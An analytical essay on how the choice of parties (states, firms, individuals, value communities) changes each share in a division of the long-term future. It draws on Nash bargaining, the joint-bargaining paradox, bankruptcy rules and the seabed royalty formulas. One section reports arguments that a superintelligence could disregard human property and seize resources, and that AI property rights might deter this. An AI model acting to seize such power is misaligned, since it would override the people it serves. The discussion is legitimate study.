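# Nations, firms, individuals or value communities as the parties to dividing the long-term future

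## What is being divided, and who could be a party to the division

A number of philosophers and AI researchers expect advanced AI to give people and their successors access to far more energy, matter and space, on Earth and beyond it, than humanity now uses. If they are right, someone will have to decide how to divide these long-term resources. The decision could take the form of a treaty, a company's charter, a vote, or a set of instructions that developers write into an AI system. Each of these assumes a list of parties, where a party is whoever counts as one negotiator. The parties could be states, companies, individuals, or communities of people who share a view of what is good. Choosing among these changes the shares that the same eight billion people receive, so the choice of parties is already part of the division.

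### Why a division might come soon, and why it might last

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, unless the world agreed to slow down. In their simple model, this requires research effort to grow about a thousandfold over the decade. They raise the requirement to ten thousandfold to allow for experiments that can't be sped up and equipment that takes time to build, and projected growth in AI research capability still exceeds it by a wide margin. That allowance is a round guess, and sceptics who think that laboratories, more than ideas, set the pace of science will dispute it.

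Industry could speed up as well. The supply of factory workers limits how fast output can grow, and robots that build robots would lift that limit. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year could work about five times the worker's hours, returning $250,000 a year, less about $25,000 for power and wear. It would pay for itself in under six months, and an owner who spent all the returns on more robots would double their number in about the same time.

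Growth of this kind leads into space, where far more energy is available. Humanity's energy use is roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Earth receives only about two billionths of the Sun's output. Whoever first builds industry in space could outgrow everyone else without a war and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used a lead in military technology to expand its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its power to that land.

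Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach of anything that leaves Earth today at up to the speed of light. That is less than 5% of the observable galaxies, because the expansion of space carries the rest away too fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a lower figure of about 10 billion reachable galaxies, with around 100 billion stars each. Divided among eight billion people, these estimates give between 1.25 and 2.5 galaxies per person, or more than 100 billion stars. Ord warns that the standard model of cosmology behind his figure is not settled science, and that the limits would change if the expansion of space turned out not to accelerate.

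There is no physical reason to rush. Three galaxies become unreachable with every year of delay, but Ord points out that waiting a million years would lose only about 0.02% of the total, and losing a fifth would take a billion years. Rivalry, however, could make the parties hurry. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill therefore suggests that countries could delay the division by temporarily banning large claims on space resources or requiring multilateral approval for them, and by putting expiry dates in any agreements they make.

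There is a counter-pressure to settle the terms of a division before expansion begins. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way. Delegates from the supercluster's edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would need another 55 million to get back. Nobody could easily check whether a distant galaxy was keeping its side of a bargain. Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide things is before the first self-replicating probes leave. Each faction could get its own region, or every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of everyone's aims, which would remove the incentive to grab more than one's share. He doubts that aims would stay fixed for billions of years in systems that learn, as the second arrangement requires.

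Early terms may also be hard to revise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make very durable commitments possible. In their example, two nations have automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, which could stay in force even after both nations regretted signing it. A mistake about who counted as a party could last as long as the treaty.

### Four candidates

MacAskill, writing about space, names countries, companies and individuals as possible recipients. Tomasik lists nations, ideologies and individuals. Together the two lists contain four candidates, and there is a short argument for each.

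States are candidates because they have the courts and armies to enforce an agreement. Companies build and own the AI systems from which the new wealth would come, so a deal without them may have nothing to distribute. The argument for individuals is that only they have lives that go well or badly, whereas a state or firm matters through the people in it. Value communities, such as religions or moral schools, are candidates because the disagreement is about their values. If one group wants to fill a galaxy with wildlife and another wants to leave it empty, that division does not match national borders or company ownership.

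The lines between nations, firms, individuals and value communities are not sharp. MacAskill thinks that whichever project first controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might grow into something like a world government even if it began as a company. On his account, the project has to decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If controlling the AI amounts to controlling the world, then for a while that board decides what happens next, including whether anyone else gets a say, so by default it is the only party to the division.

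AI may make persons harder to count. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that some digital minds have moral standing and so deserve political representation. If each running copy had one vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the power. Any division among persons therefore needs a rule for whether a mind and its copies count as one person or several.

### Four questions that get run together

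"Who should divide the future?" contains at least four separate questions: who negotiates, whose interests count, how much weight each interest gets, and who ultimately receives and controls each share. People who answer one often think they have answered all four.

Suppose Teresa is a Portuguese nurse and a practising Catholic whose pension fund holds shares in a company that develops AI. If states are the parties, ministers negotiate for her. Her interests count because she holds a passport, her weight depends on how much Portugal can extract from larger countries, and the share goes to a treasury that may not spend it as she would like. If companies are the parties, a board negotiates, and she matters in proportion to the small stake that her pension fund votes on her behalf. But she receives money, which she can spend as she likes when her pension pays out. If value communities are the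 parties, bishops might negotiate for her. They could secure something that neither the minister nor the board would think to ask for, perhaps a say in what kinds of minds anyone may create, but she could not spend it, and she may disagree with her bishops about what kinds of minds should be allowed.

If the list mixes kinds of party, Teresa counts three times. Her neighbour, who has no savings and no church, counts once.

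The parties that negotiate a division need not be the ones that benefit from it or control the shares. Two governments could negotiate a treaty that gave every living person, including citizens of countries excluded from the talks, an equal share to hold personally. Or every person could vote, with one vote each, to put everything into a common trust that no individual controlled. Small children, animals and people not yet born can have interests that count, but they cannot negotiate, so somebody else has to represent them.

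### What each side has without a deal

Whether a party gains from an agreement depends on what it would have had otherwise. In Tomasik's main example, two movements race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner imposes its values on everything. Two people can stand in for these movements. Nils is a deep ecologist who wants wild ecosystems to stay as they are, predators included. Ruth wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even at the cost of most habitats. Each has a 50% chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. This pair of values, 50 and 50, is the disagreement point, which is what each party can expect on average without an agreement.

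Now Ruth proposes removing about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those Nils would least mind losing, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and keeping some specimens of everything. Nils and Ruth each rate this at about 60, which is 10 points better than the race. The surplus is the amount an agreement adds to the total the parties would have had without it. Here it is 20, if a point on Nils's scale is worth as much as a point on Ruth's. Neither has changed the other's mind, but each has given way where they cared less. Writers on the subject call this moral trade.

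The terms of a bargain depend on each party's odds of winning the race. If Nils has an 80% chance of winning, his disagreement point is 80, so he would reject an offer worth 60. Some bargain may still be better than the race for both of them, but it will strongly favor him. Tomasik accepts that bargains follow power, whatever people feel about equal say. This is plausible as a prediction, but it does not show that a division by power would be fair, and he does not claim that it would.

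It does affect who can be a party, however. Ruth on her own has no chance of winning a race to build advanced AI. A movement of millions might have a small chance, and a large state a real one. If the parties are individuals and power determines their disagreement points, nearly everyone's disagreement point is close to zero. An equal share for each person therefore needs some other support, such as a moral argument that the powerful accept or a threat that people can only make together. Bargaining theory, and above all a formula of John Nash's, deals with how a disagreement point translates into a share.

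Some parties would rather fight than compromise. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it is worth M²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of winning all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent prefers to fight. MacAskill's case for sharing power after superintelligence relies on the opposite attitude, that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole. The two are worth the same to somebody who values every slice equally, so the guaranteed share is better only if later slices matter less than earlier ones. That seems true of most people's wish for comfort and safety, but it is much less obvious for a value community that wants as much as possible of one thing.

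Distance makes moral trade harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example in which Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which is what Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, cares about. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From far away, computing that produces pleasure looks much like computing that runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, after keeping his side of the deal all that time. The paper proposes putting an AI guard on every probe that prevents violations on the spot and can enforce contracts, an idea that comes from the AI 2040 plan for space.

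### Whether any claim would survive

These questions may be moot if a superintelligence does not respect existing property rights. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen (2026) rejects the idea, which he attributes to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner among others, that today's AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. He argues that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it, and that the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better arms. A superintelligence would be stronger than every court and army that now enforces title deeds, and to it a deed would be an entry in a database. Many such systems might respect one another's property, but they would not extend that arrangement to humans, just as people do not honour the boundaries that dogs mark on trees. He adds that even an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason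 to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Lermen had tentatively put on the same list, replied in the comments under Lermen's essay. He agreed that property might well not survive, and that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. But he thinks there is a strong possibility that AI will be aligned the way companies now attempt, by training a model to follow a written specification. Under such a specification, the model should serve its users, obey the law, and defer to a corporate board that can change the rules. If that works, government and commerce after superintelligence would develop from what exists now, and money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. Lermen answered that companies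 write these specifications for chatbots, and that training a model to act on one is a long way from making it want to.

Another reply is that AIs could have their own reason to respect human property. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AI systems own property so that they would have something to lose if the property system collapsed. Seizing human property would then be unattractive even where it was easy, because each AI owner would fear being next. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AIs would not steal from humans or kill them, since that would undermine a system extremely valuable to them. The disagreement with Lermen is over whether AIs could draw a stable line between their own property and ours. An AI that expects its successors to outclass it has more reason to worry about a rule under which the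 outclassed lose everything than an AI that expects to stay on top.

If Lermen is right about misaligned AI, there will be no division among humans, and the choice of parties won't matter. Where people do keep control, his argument weakens shareholders' claims more than states', because shares give little power over a board that commands the AI, or over a government that commands the board. His remark about well-aligned AI makes the choice of parties more important, because if the old distribution of wealth lapses, it can't serve as the default, and whoever draws up the list of parties decides more than before. Any plan to divide long-term resources therefore assumes that humans keep enough control for an agreement to be binding, and that the few who hold that control want or need to include other parties.

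## How the number and size of the parties changes each share

A disagreement point alone does not determine each party's share. If Nils and Ruth can gain 20 points by compromising, they still have to settle how to split them. The rule economists most often use comes from a paper John Nash published in 1950. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet and proved that only one division meets them all. The economist Rasmusen counts four conditions. Efficiency means that no other division would be better for both bargainers. Symmetry means that swapping the bargainers' labels changes nothing. Invariance means that the outcome does not depend on the scale used to measure each bargainer's satisfaction. The last condition is that removing options the bargainers would not have chosen anyway does not change the outcome.

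Only the division with the largest product of gains meets all four. A party's gain is what it receives minus its disagreement point. Nash proved this result for two bargainers, and Ray and Vohra (2025) note that it extends easily to any number. Suppose three parties have a surplus of 0.3 to share. If each gains 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they gain 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, it drops to 0.00075. For a fixed total, the product is largest when the gains are equal.

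Some parties may count for more than others, and then the symmetry condition has to go. Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing, in 1972, the solutions that remain without it. Each party has a weight, and the agreement maximises the product of the gains after raising each gain to the power of its party's weight. For two parties that product is

(x₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^w₂

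where x is what a party receives, d is its disagreement point and w is its weight.

The answer is simple if the parties value resources linearly, meaning that the last galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each party contributes its weight times the logarithm of its gain. At the maximum, moving a sliver of the surplus from one party to another can't raise that sum, and this holds only if the ratio of weight to gain is the same for everyone. Gains are therefore proportional to weights:

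share = disagreement point + (own weight ÷ sum of all weights) × surplus

### Three parties become two

Suppose A, B and C can divide resources worth 1 in total. If the talks fail, A could secure 0.5, and B and C could secure 0.1 each. An agreement therefore adds 0.3. With equal weights, each party gains 0.1, so A gets 0.6 and B and C get 0.2 each.

Now B and C send one delegation. Together they could still secure only 0.2 without a deal, so the surplus is still 0.3, but two parties share it instead of three. Each party takes 0.15, which leaves A with 0.65 and B and C with 0.35, or 0.175 each. B and C have each lost an eighth of their share by negotiating together, though no one's strength or wishes have changed.

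The effect is larger when nobody can secure anything alone. Each of the three parties gets 1/3 if they bargain separately. If B and C merge, A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each, so B and C each lose a quarter of their share. The list of parties matters more when the surplus makes up more of the total, because each party first receives its disagreement point and only the surplus is divided by weight. If most of the reachable galaxies are worth something only under an agreement that prevents a war over them, nearly all of the total is surplus, and the outcome depends mostly on the list of parties.

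Splitting, by contrast, raises a party's share. If A sends two delegations, each with a disagreement point of 0.25, four parties share the surplus and A's two take half of it, so A again ends up with 0.65. If A sends ten delegations, they take ten twelfths of the surplus, which leaves A with 0.75 and B and C with 0.125 each. B and C could reply by splitting too, and the formula sets no limit on this, so somebody has to fix the list of parties.

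States could plausibly gain by splitting or by staying separate. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received an equal share, the 27 countries of the European Union would together hold 14% of the total. If they joined as one party, they would hold one share in 167, or about 0.6%. A religion can split more easily than a state, since founding a new church requires no territory or army.

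### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi noticed the loss from merging in his work on bargaining. It contradicts the common belief that people band together to get better terms. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under their solution, forming a coalition never benefits its members in a pure bargaining situation, where there is no surplus unless everyone agrees. It can benefit them when some of the parties can make a deal without the rest.

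Trade unions belong to the second group of cases. An employer can replace one worker more easily than all of them, so a union changes what each side would have if the talks failed. In the example, where A still has 0.5, the formula shows that B and C do better together only if their alliance could secure more than 0.3 on its own, compared with the 0.2 in total that they could secure separately. Joining could also weaken A. If it reduced A's disagreement point from 0.5 to 0.4 without raising their own, B and C would break even, with 0.2 each. Small countries may gain by uniting if this gives them a shared launch site or a credible threat of sanctions, but they won't if they only sign as one party.

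Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reworks an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which the same alliance can raise or lower its members' shares. Players 1 and 2 can make 1 each alone, player 3 can make about 2.69 alone, and all three together can make about 5.19. If players 1 and 2 can make 2.5 as a pair, joining forces raises each one's expected share from 1.219 to 1.25. But if private information prevents them from cooperating well, so that the pair can make only 2, joining forces lowers each one's expected share from 1.135 to 1.125. The pair can then make no more than its members could make separately, which is also true of B and C.

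Chae and Heidhues argue that a pair counts for no more than one person because players who merge reduce their several "rights to talk" to one. Vidal-Puga takes up this explanation and builds a procedure that gives the phrase an exact meaning. Inside each group, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and the others vote on it. The procedure then draws one group's proposal at random and puts it to the other groups. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposing group drops out with only what its members can make alone, which gives both sides a reason to settle.

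In an earlier version of the procedure, every group's proposal was equally likely to be drawn, so a pair had no more influence than a single player. Vidal-Puga made a group's chance proportional to its size. The pair that could make only 2 then takes two thirds of the remaining surplus instead of half, and its members get 1.167 each, so joining now helps them. A later version, Vidal Puga (2007), gives the general result that a group has a weight equal to its size when its members keep their right to talk.

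This gives B and C the same shares as before. The pair has a weight of 2 against A's 1, so it gets 0.2 of the 0.3 surplus, and each member again ends up with 0.2.

### Weights as numbers of people

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, linked weights to head counts by proving that the unequal-weight solutions are exactly those that arise from the equal-weight solution when the bargainers are replicated.

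For example, two parties, neither of which can secure anything alone, have to divide a region of space. One wants to build industry there, and the other wants to leave it wild. With equal weights, each gets half. If the advocate of wilderness is replaced by two people who want exactly the same thing, and each values every wild part as much as the original advocate did, the product to maximise becomes the industrial share times the square of the wild share. It is largest when two thirds of the region stays wild. Doubling the original advocate's weight would have given the same answer.

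The replicas differ from B and C in one respect. B and C have to divide whatever their side wins, while both advocates enjoy the whole wild region. Extra seats are therefore worth more to a value community, such as one that wants galaxies left alone, than to a group of people who each want something for private use.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, use a few conditions, including a consistency requirement, to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant power, alpha, of at least zero. If alpha is 0, all groups have equal power whatever their size, and the joint-bargaining paradox appears in full. If alpha is 1, a group's power is proportional to its size. If alpha is one half, the pair of B and C has a weight of about 1.41 against A's 1, so each of them gets about 0.188, which is between 0.175 and 0.2.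 India has about 154,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, and with the same alpha it would have about 390 times Tuvalu's weight.

The conditions leave alpha open, so whoever designs the negotiation has to choose it. If every party has to sign, a value close to 0 seems more likely, because a delegation representing a billion people can withhold only one signature, just like a delegation representing ten thousand. Large countries then do better through their disagreement points. Negotiators could still give large countries more weight in a treaty or voting rule, but the small parties would have to accept it.

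Weighting by size also encourages parties to add members who contribute nothing. Vidal-Puga discusses a case in which players 1 and 2 can together produce 1 and a third player adds nothing to any group. Without the third player, players 1 and 2 split the total equally. If the third joins player 2 and keeps a right to talk, the pair has two voices out of three and takes two thirds. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that a player who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. But in a division of the long-term future, the same rule would reward anyone who could easily produce extra members, for instance by copying digital minds.

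Imai and Watanabe report a more favourable result for coalitions. In one model of several players splitting a dollar, forming a coalition did not affect the outcome. They also give a pure bargaining example where the intuition that joining helps could be correct. The paradox therefore depends on how the members make decisions and proposals, as well as on what they can secure.

### Claims that nobody can gain by merging or splitting

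Merging and splitting change the Nash shares. A neighbouring field has an exact answer to whether some other rule is immune to both. It studies how to divide something when several people have claims on it and there isn't enough to pay them all, as when a company goes bankrupt. *Claims Problems* (2014), a survey, dates the formal study of these problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill.

Under most rules for dividing an estate among creditors, claimants can gain by splitting or merging their claims. One of the best known is the Talmudic rule, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied. When the estate is smaller than half of all the claims, it pays everybody the same amount, except that nobody receives more than half their claim. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) applies it to creditors with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 on an estate of 400, who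 receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor transfers half its claim to a subsidiary, the claims become 100, 200, 300, 200 and 200. The smallest creditor still receives 50 and the others receive 87.5 each, so the largest creditor and its subsidiary together collect 175 instead of 125. When the estate is larger than half the claims, creditors can gain by merging instead. With the original four claims and an estate of 700, the two smallest creditors get 50 and about 117 separately, but 200 if they combine.

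The proportional rule pays each creditor the same fraction of its claim, and it is the only bankruptcy rule under which no creditor can gain by merging or splitting. O'Neill's earlier proof also assumed that the rule treats equal claims equally, is continuous at one or more points, and is unaffected by people with claims of zero. De Frutos showed that these three assumptions are unnecessary.

The main step of the proof takes claims that add up to 1,000, each a multiple of 100, and splits them into ten claims of 100. A rule that gives nobody a reason to merge or split claims has to treat these ten identical claims alike, so each receives a tenth of the estate. Someone whose original claim was 300 holds three of them, so that claim must also receive three tenths, or they would gain or lose by splitting it. Claims that don't divide so evenly lie between two that do, which forces their shares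 to be proportional too.

For this theorem, De Frutos assumes that the claims add up to at least the value of the estate, that payments are never negative and use up the whole estate, and that the rule applies to any number of creditors, including new ones that a split creates. The first assumption may not hold for the long-term future, because the resources may be far larger than the sum of the claims if those claims are people's present wealth or their countries' output. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) drop this assumption in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, so their version covers surpluses as well as shortfalls. It requires only three potential claimants, and only pairs need to be unable to gain by merging or splitting. Payments must still add up to the total and cannot be negative.

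Ju and colleagues also show exactly how the Nash solution falls short. They consider a weaker test, in which the list of parties stays fixed and members of a group may only move claims among themselves. Equal division passes this test, and so does any rule that gives each party its claim and then divides the remainder by fixed weights. The Nash solution in the linear case has this form, with disagreement points in place of claims. If B hands half of its 0.1 to C, then B gets 0.15 and C gets 0.25, so their total is still 0.4. That total changes when the number of parties changes, not when B and C move disagreement points between themselves.

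Dividing everything in proportion to disagreement points would stop merging and splitting from changing the shares, but it can be very unfavourable to the weak. In the example, A would get 5/7 of the total, about 0.714, and B and C would get about 0.143 each whether they merged or not. This is less than either of them receives from the Nash solution even after a merger that hurts them. The rule is also undefined when nobody can secure anything alone.

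Some lists of parties also don't need protection against both merging and splitting. De Frutos points out that in practice creditors may be able to do only one of these. A bank can split its claim among subsidiaries, while the holders of a firm's debts may only be able to merge. People can form alliances but can't divide into two people, so equal shares per person, which never reward merging, are already safe among human beings.

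### The same world, divided four ways

Long-term resources could be divided in proportion to people, output or wealth. The theorem does not determine which measure to use, and all three are equally resistant to merging and splitting. The table gives the shares of five countries under each measure and under an equal share for each of the 193 members of the United Nations. The number in brackets is the share per citizen as a multiple of an equal share for everyone on Earth. All figures are approximate.

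| Country | Equal by state | By population | By GDP | By household wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.52% (0.12) | 4.2% (1) | 26% (6.2) | 35% (8) |
| China | 0.52% (0.03) | 17.2% (1) | 16.5% (0.96) | 19% (1.1) |
| India | 0.52% (0.03) | 17.8% (1) | 3.5% (0.2) | 3.4% (0.2) |
| Nigeria | 0.52% (0.18) | 2.9% (1) | 0.24% (0.08) | under 0.2% (under 0.1) |
| Tuvalu | 0.52% (4,500) | 0.0001% (1) | 0.00006% (0.5) | no estimate |

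Population figures come from United Nations estimates for 2025, and GDP figures come from International Monetary Fund estimates for the same year at market exchange rates. The wealth shares of the first three countries come from 2024 estimates by the bank UBS, whose survey leaves out Nigeria and Tuvalu. The limit for Nigeria comes from older Credit Suisse estimates.

The United States would receive about 67 times as much under a division by wealth as under an equal division by state. India does best by far under a division by population, which would give it five times as much as a division by GDP. China's share is nearly the same by population, GDP or wealth, so its government has less reason than India's to care which of these a treaty uses, but it has strong reason to oppose equal shares per state. Nigeria also does best by population, but its second choice would be equal shares per state,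 ahead of GDP and wealth. A country gets more from equal shares per state than from a division by population if it has fewer than about 43 million people, the average population of a member state.

On Ord's estimate, equal shares per state would give each Tuvaluan nearly 11,000 galaxies and each Indian about a fourteenth of one. Equal shares per person would give everyone about 2.4 galaxies, and a division by household wealth would give the average American about 20.

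The shares also depend on how output is measured. At purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, the United States produces about 15% of world output and India more than 8%, according to IMF estimates. Negotiators could also combine measures. Ju and colleagues show that a weighted average of several proportional divisions still gives parties no incentive to merge or split, so long as the weights depend only on the totals. Dividing the future half by population and half by GDP would give China about 17%, the United States 15% and India 11%. Adding a small equal amount for each state, as a concession to countries like Tuvalu, would bring back the incentive to split.

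National averages hide the spread of wealth inside countries. *If the stars were given out today* calculates individuals' shares if people divided space in proportion to their present wealth. It assumes about $450 trillion of household wealth worldwide and 2 × 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe, so each dollar corresponds to about 4.4 million stars. If humanity reached only the Milky Way, with its 100 billion stars, each star would correspond to about $4,500 of wealth.

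On the larger estimate, people with less than $10,000, who are 39.5% of the population in this calculation, would get about 3 billion stars each on average. People with between $10,000 and $100,000 would get about 74 billion, those with between $100,000 and $1 million about 600 billion, and millionaires about 8 trillion. An equal division would give each person 250 billion, so the two poorest groups, who are 82% of the population, would get less than an equal share on average. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would each get around five million times as many stars as the Milky Way contains.

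Three billion stars is still an enormous amount, and *If the stars were given out today* suggests that it is hard to imagine anyone being left unsatisfied. That is a fair point about comfort, but it is less reassuring if the shares carry influence over the rest of the universe, or if humanity reaches only the Milky Way, where the poorest 39.5% would get on average less than a sixth of a star each and each millionaire about 400.

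### Hidden weights, and where they stop working

In the linear case, choosing a unit amounts to choosing a weight for each person. B and C's merger gave the same result as if all three had bargained separately with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If states are the parties, have equal weights and divide their gains equally among their citizens, then each citizen's implicit weight is one divided by the country's population, and one Tuvaluan counts as much as about 154,000 Indians. Advocates of equal shares per state may have good reasons, such as protecting small countries from large ones, but they have to defend that ratio. Setting each state's weight equal to its population would keep states as the negotiators and give all citizens equal implicit weights.

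This translation assumes that changing the unit doesn't change the disagreement points, but it often does. If a state's citizens became parties themselves, their disagreement points, each close to zero, would add up to much less than the state's, and more of the total would be surplus. Individual weights can still describe the result afterwards, but population alone wouldn't have been enough to calculate them.

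The simple formula also ignores what smaller groups could secure by working together. Suppose B and C could secure 0.45 together but negotiate separately. The formula offers them 0.4 in total, so they would do better to leave. Ray and Vohra write that economists lack a widely applicable account of how to divide a surplus when smaller groups have such alternatives. Their approach requires the agreement to give each group at least as much as it could secure. B and C then get 0.225 each and A gets 0.55. If B and C merge before the talks, they start from 0.45, split the remaining 0.05 with A, and get about 0.238 each.

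The linear assumption fails for any party that values additional resources less as its share grows. Suppose two parties have equal weights and nothing without a deal. One values resources linearly, while the other's satisfaction grows only with the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first party two thirds and the second one third. A government or a movement that wants as many galaxies as possible would bargain harder than the individuals it represents, so changing the unit can change how strongly the parties want more resources as well as how many parties there are.

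This picture fits value communities even less well, because an agreement between them may not divide a fixed total. Ruth and Nils each got 60 from their compromise, which no weights on a fixed total of 100 could give them both. Changing the parties from states to value communities can change which trades people think to propose, and so the size of the surplus.

Even when the parties are states, the table's per-citizen figures assume that each country divides its share equally at home. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi model two countries negotiating a treaty that creates winners and losers within each. They study how bargaining within a country affects its power abroad and the inequality among its citizens. A government that needs votes from citizens who would lose from a treaty may hold out for better terms than one that can sign alone, and it would have to give those voters a larger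 share of what it won.

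## One country, one claim: the deep seabed and satellite orbits

States already share out some resources that lie outside every national border, and only states can be parties to these arrangements. Two of these resources, metal ore on the deep seabed and the geostationary orbit, resemble what a division of space might involve. The ore lies in potato-sized lumps far from any coast. The orbit is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles as fast as the Earth turns and so appears to stay still in the sky. In both places the rules give a country of ten thousand people the same formal standing as a country of a billion.

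### Who acts for mankind

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, gives coastal states rights over the seabed near their shores. The area beyond those zones covers around 54% of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The Convention calls this area and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over any of it, and nobody may acquire its minerals except under the Convention's rules. Mining must benefit mankind as a whole, with particular attention to developing states.

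The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on behalf of mankind, which can't negotiate for itself. Its members are the states that have joined the Convention, plus the European Union. Each of the roughly 170 members has one vote in the Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's.

The 36-member Council has more say over mining, and its seats are allocated by interest as well as geography. Four go to large consumers of the minerals, four to large investors in seabed mining, four to major exporters and six to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked countries. The other 18 are allocated to balance the world's regions. When the Council can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can usually decide, unless most members of any of the first three groups, or most of the Council's developing states, object. Three large consumers can therefore stop a measure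 that the other 33 members want. The rules for sharing money need full consensus, so any Council member can veto them, but no state outside the Council can.

### A formula for sharing royalties

The Authority has no mining royalties to share yet, but its Finance Committee has studied how to share them. The committee received three alternative formulas, each assessed by standard measures of inequality and social welfare (International Seabed Authority, 2023). It also asked for a web model showing what any member would get.

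The main ingredients are a state's share of population and a "social distribution weight", which rises as average income falls. How steeply it rises depends on a number, η, for how much less an extra dollar matters as its recipient gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The International Seabed Authority's *ISA Technical Study No. 31* includes an estimate of η from revealed preference, meaning from actual choices. The simplest way to combine the ingredients is to multiply them:

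claim = population share × (world average income ÷ national average income)^η

Each state then receives its claim divided by the sum of all members' claims.

With η at 1 and the estimates in the earlier table, Nigeria's claim is about 156,000 times Tuvalu's. Nigeria's output per person is about 0.08 of the world average, so its weight is 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5. Tuvalu's is about half the world average, so its weight is 2. Nigeria also has about 25,000 times as many people, and 25,000 × 12.5 ÷ 2 is about 156,000. If Tuvalu receives $1,000, or about 10 cents per person, Nigeria receives about $156 million, or 66 cents per person.

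The International Seabed Authority discusses using a geometric mean in an update of its 2019 report on sharing. If each state's claim is the square root of the product of its population share and its weight, Nigeria receives about $395,000 for every $1,000 that goes to Tuvalu, and each Tuvaluan gets about 63 times as much as each Nigerian. Without the square root, each Nigerian would get more than each Tuvaluan. Taking the square root has the same effect as setting alpha to one half in Chae and Moulin's family of solutions. It also rewards splitting, since a small state that divided into two equal halves would raise its combined payment by about 41%.

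Multiplying avoids that problem only when the two halves are equally rich. Suppose half of a country's people earn half the world average and the other half earn one and a half times as much as the world average. The country's average equals the world's, so its weight is 1. If the halves were separate countries and η were 1, their weights would be 2 and two thirds, and their combined claim would be a third larger than the single country's. Poor people who share a country with rich people lose under any formula that uses national averages.

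Under either version the money goes to governments. The same update treats the state party, not the individual, as the unit for the common heritage. A government would collect money because its people are many and poor, but the formula would not require it to pay them.

Seabed mining could leave some states worse off overall. If new supply lowers the price of cobalt, countries that export cobalt from mines on land will earn less. The International Seabed Authority (2022) describes an Economic Assistance Fund for developing countries in this position, but the commission that would set the criteria for access doesn't exist yet. The Finance Committee has also considered alternatives to direct payments, and the technical study discusses a Seabed Sustainability Fund. This fund would keep the money in common, so states would argue over who directs it instead of over national shares.

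The sums may be small in any case. In research published by Greenpeace (2026), a legal scholar and a development economist conclude that developing countries would get only token payments under the current proposals. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, and nobody can check a royalty forecast for an industry that has not started. But the conclusion fits the arithmetic, since a modest sum divided among some 170 governments would leave little for each.

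### Mining without the Authority

A company needs a member state to sponsor its application to the Authority. The Metals Company, which is Canadian, obtained exploration rights through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. The subsidiaries' areas came from a reserve meant for developing states. An applicant from a rich country has to offer enough seabed for two mines, and the Authority adds half of it to this reserve. The rule was supposed to give poor countries a place in the industry, but it gave Nauru and Tonga the role of sponsoring a foreign company's project.

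In June 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline. Whether it could approve mining without finished rules is disputed, and as of early 2026 it had approved no commercial contract.

The United States never joined the Convention, although a later agreement reserved a Council seat for it if it joined. Under a 1980 law, it claims the right to license its citizens to mine the seabed as a freedom of the high seas. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up these licences, and The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary within days.

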